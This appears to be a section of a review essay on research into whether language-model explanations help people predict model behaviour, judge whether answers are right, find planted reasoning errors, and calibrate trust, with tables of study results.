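The students' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The round with explanations always came second, so practice could explain a gain that small. Hong and Roth overstate the result for people when they write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" predictions by people and by language models.

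The students' written comments suggest that they did well when an explanation contained a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question, such as that school lunch programmes feed eligible pupils. They did badly when a detail only sounded relevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

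Two language models also made predictions, and explanations seemed to help them far more than the students. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. Unlike the students, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, seeing GPT-4's reasoning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy from 48 to 81 per cent. The share of questions it guessed on rose from 57 to 91 per cent, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84 to 88 per cent, so most of the gain came from guessing more often. The models' yes-or-no predictions also matched the students' only about 60 per cent of the time, so they are a poor guide to what people would learn.

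Newer chatbots don't necessarily write more useful explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test on two Qwen models, again without human participants. Five other models, ranging up to Claude Opus 4.8, made the predictions. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't improve the predictions. After further training, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the trained models confidently said that specific changes would alter their behaviour, and were often wrong.

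### Judging whether the answer is right

Most chatbot users care more about whether the present answer is right than about the next one. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge answers that BERT, an older language model, gave to questions about short passages. For instance, when asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death, BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", although the passage gave the title as Khagan. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

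Some participants saw heatmaps over the words of the passage, and others saw a short text. ChatGPT's texts justified BERT's answers, not its own. The researchers had told ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The human explanations of wrong answers came from people who had made mistakes themselves. All participants believed an AI had written everything.

| Explanation | Correct judgments |
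|---|---|
| *Heatmap questions:* none | 79.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Words highlighted by people | 71.9% |
| Only BERT's answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| *Text questions:* none | 72.5% |
| Written by people | 76.7% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Sentence taken from the passage | 67.5% |

With only about 15 people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants clearly preferred the human highlights, rating them 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than the Integrated Gradients maps, even though the group that saw those maps was the most accurate. That group also took longer, perhaps because the scattered highlights made people go back to the passage. Across all groups, participants accepted 95 per cent of the right answers but caught only 52 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who trusted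 the AI more made more mistakes (correlation −0.38), although distrust was bound to help when half the answers were wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles with one panel of a pattern missing. Working alone, the students were right 37.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and stayed about the same (48.8 per cent) after they saw an explanation, either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

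A second experiment divided 100 other students into five groups of 20. Four groups saw AI answers, and four of every ten answers were wrong. Students who also read Claude's fluent explanations rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 per cent), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent) for students who instead saw the probability that the AI gave each option. The case for showing probabilities is weaker than it looks, because the difference across the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055) and the probabilities came from a different model, whose mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Overall accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 54 to 61 per cent.

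The researchers then tested 80 students on LSAT questions, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were again right six times out of ten. This time the chatbot's explanations did best.

| What students saw with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
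| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the explanations, students corrected more of ChatGPT-5's mistakes and did better than ChatGPT-5 alone, so the explanations did more than make its answers persuasive. An argument in words is probably easier to check against a question in words than against a pattern of shapes, which would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that the two tasks also differed in the AI model and in how informative its probabilities were. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers.

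This is the most encouraging result for chatbot explanations, but each group had only 20 students, all with a background in science or technology. The paper also prints the same test statistic for corrected mistakes and for overall accuracy, so at least one of them is probably a copying error. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. In another LSAT experiment, published in 2025 and summarised in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's help raised people's accuracy by 10 per cent, but they were still 4 per cent less accurate than the model alone.

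### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

When a chatbot writes out its steps, a reader can check them for mistakes. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, with its reasoning set out in six formats. They planted one error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong sum or a false assumption, and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find it.

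| Format | Chosen as favourite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

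Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the more structured formats but did better with plain steps. The plan format fits this description, but it led as the favourite by only two people (13 against 11). The series of smaller problems was as popular as plain steps and nearly as good for locating errors, though it caused more false alarms. Each participant judged each format only once in this test, so a few people could account for the gap in false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could have found mistakes by comparing versions, whereas a chatbot's user normally sees only one.

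Finding a wrong step is useful even if the steps don't accurately describe how GPT-5 reached its answer. But a person who has checked one solution still doesn't know which other problems GPT-5 would get wrong.

### Guessing what else a chatbot can do

People judge a chatbot's abilities from the answers they happen to see. If a person gets a college physics question right, others reasonably assume that he can also do simple sums. The same kind of assumption about a chatbot can be wrong. In one example from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), Llama 2 correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. In another, it kept track of football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question.

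The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and let people revise their estimates. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so they used software to look for pairs that would. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task and trained a small language model on them to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted that people would revise them 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after seeing a right one.

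The researchers then used these predicted beliefs to compare eight chatbots. For each question, the score was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the chatbot answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They rescaled the total so that a perfect score is 1. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the chatbot whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99 per cent sure.

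GPT-4 came first at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569, but last at the 99 per cent threshold, with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident about them. But the difference is tiny, as the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392. The score at this threshold depends almost entirely on the questions a chatbot gets wrong, so all eight scores imply that people would give a wrong answer, on average, a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right. This overconfidence is a bigger problem than the ranking, which covers models that are now old.

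Participants saw no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot's account of its reasoning would have improved their guesses. They also saw only one answer before revising a belief, while regular users see many more.

### Longer explanations and stated doubt

An explanation can affect how much people believe the answer it comes with. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read a language model's explanation of its answer and then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants knew too little to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to rely on the text.

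The models assign probabilities to their possible answers, which users don't normally see. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, these probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The models' ordinary explanations therefore did not convey much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

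The researchers next varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People were more confident after reading a long explanation than a short one, and least confident when they read only the answer and the statement of certainty. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54 per cent) than with the statement alone (57 per cent). People who can't check the content seem to take extra length as a sign of competence, even when the answer is wrong.

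People gave much lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". This helps only if the doubt is genuine, and the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's hidden probability. They therefore selected the responses in which the two happened to match, so that "not sure" went with a low probability and "sure" with a high one. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that always matched its wording to its probability, so their results don't show how people would respond to one over time. Its users would also have to rely on the developer to get the match right, because they couldn't see the probabilities.
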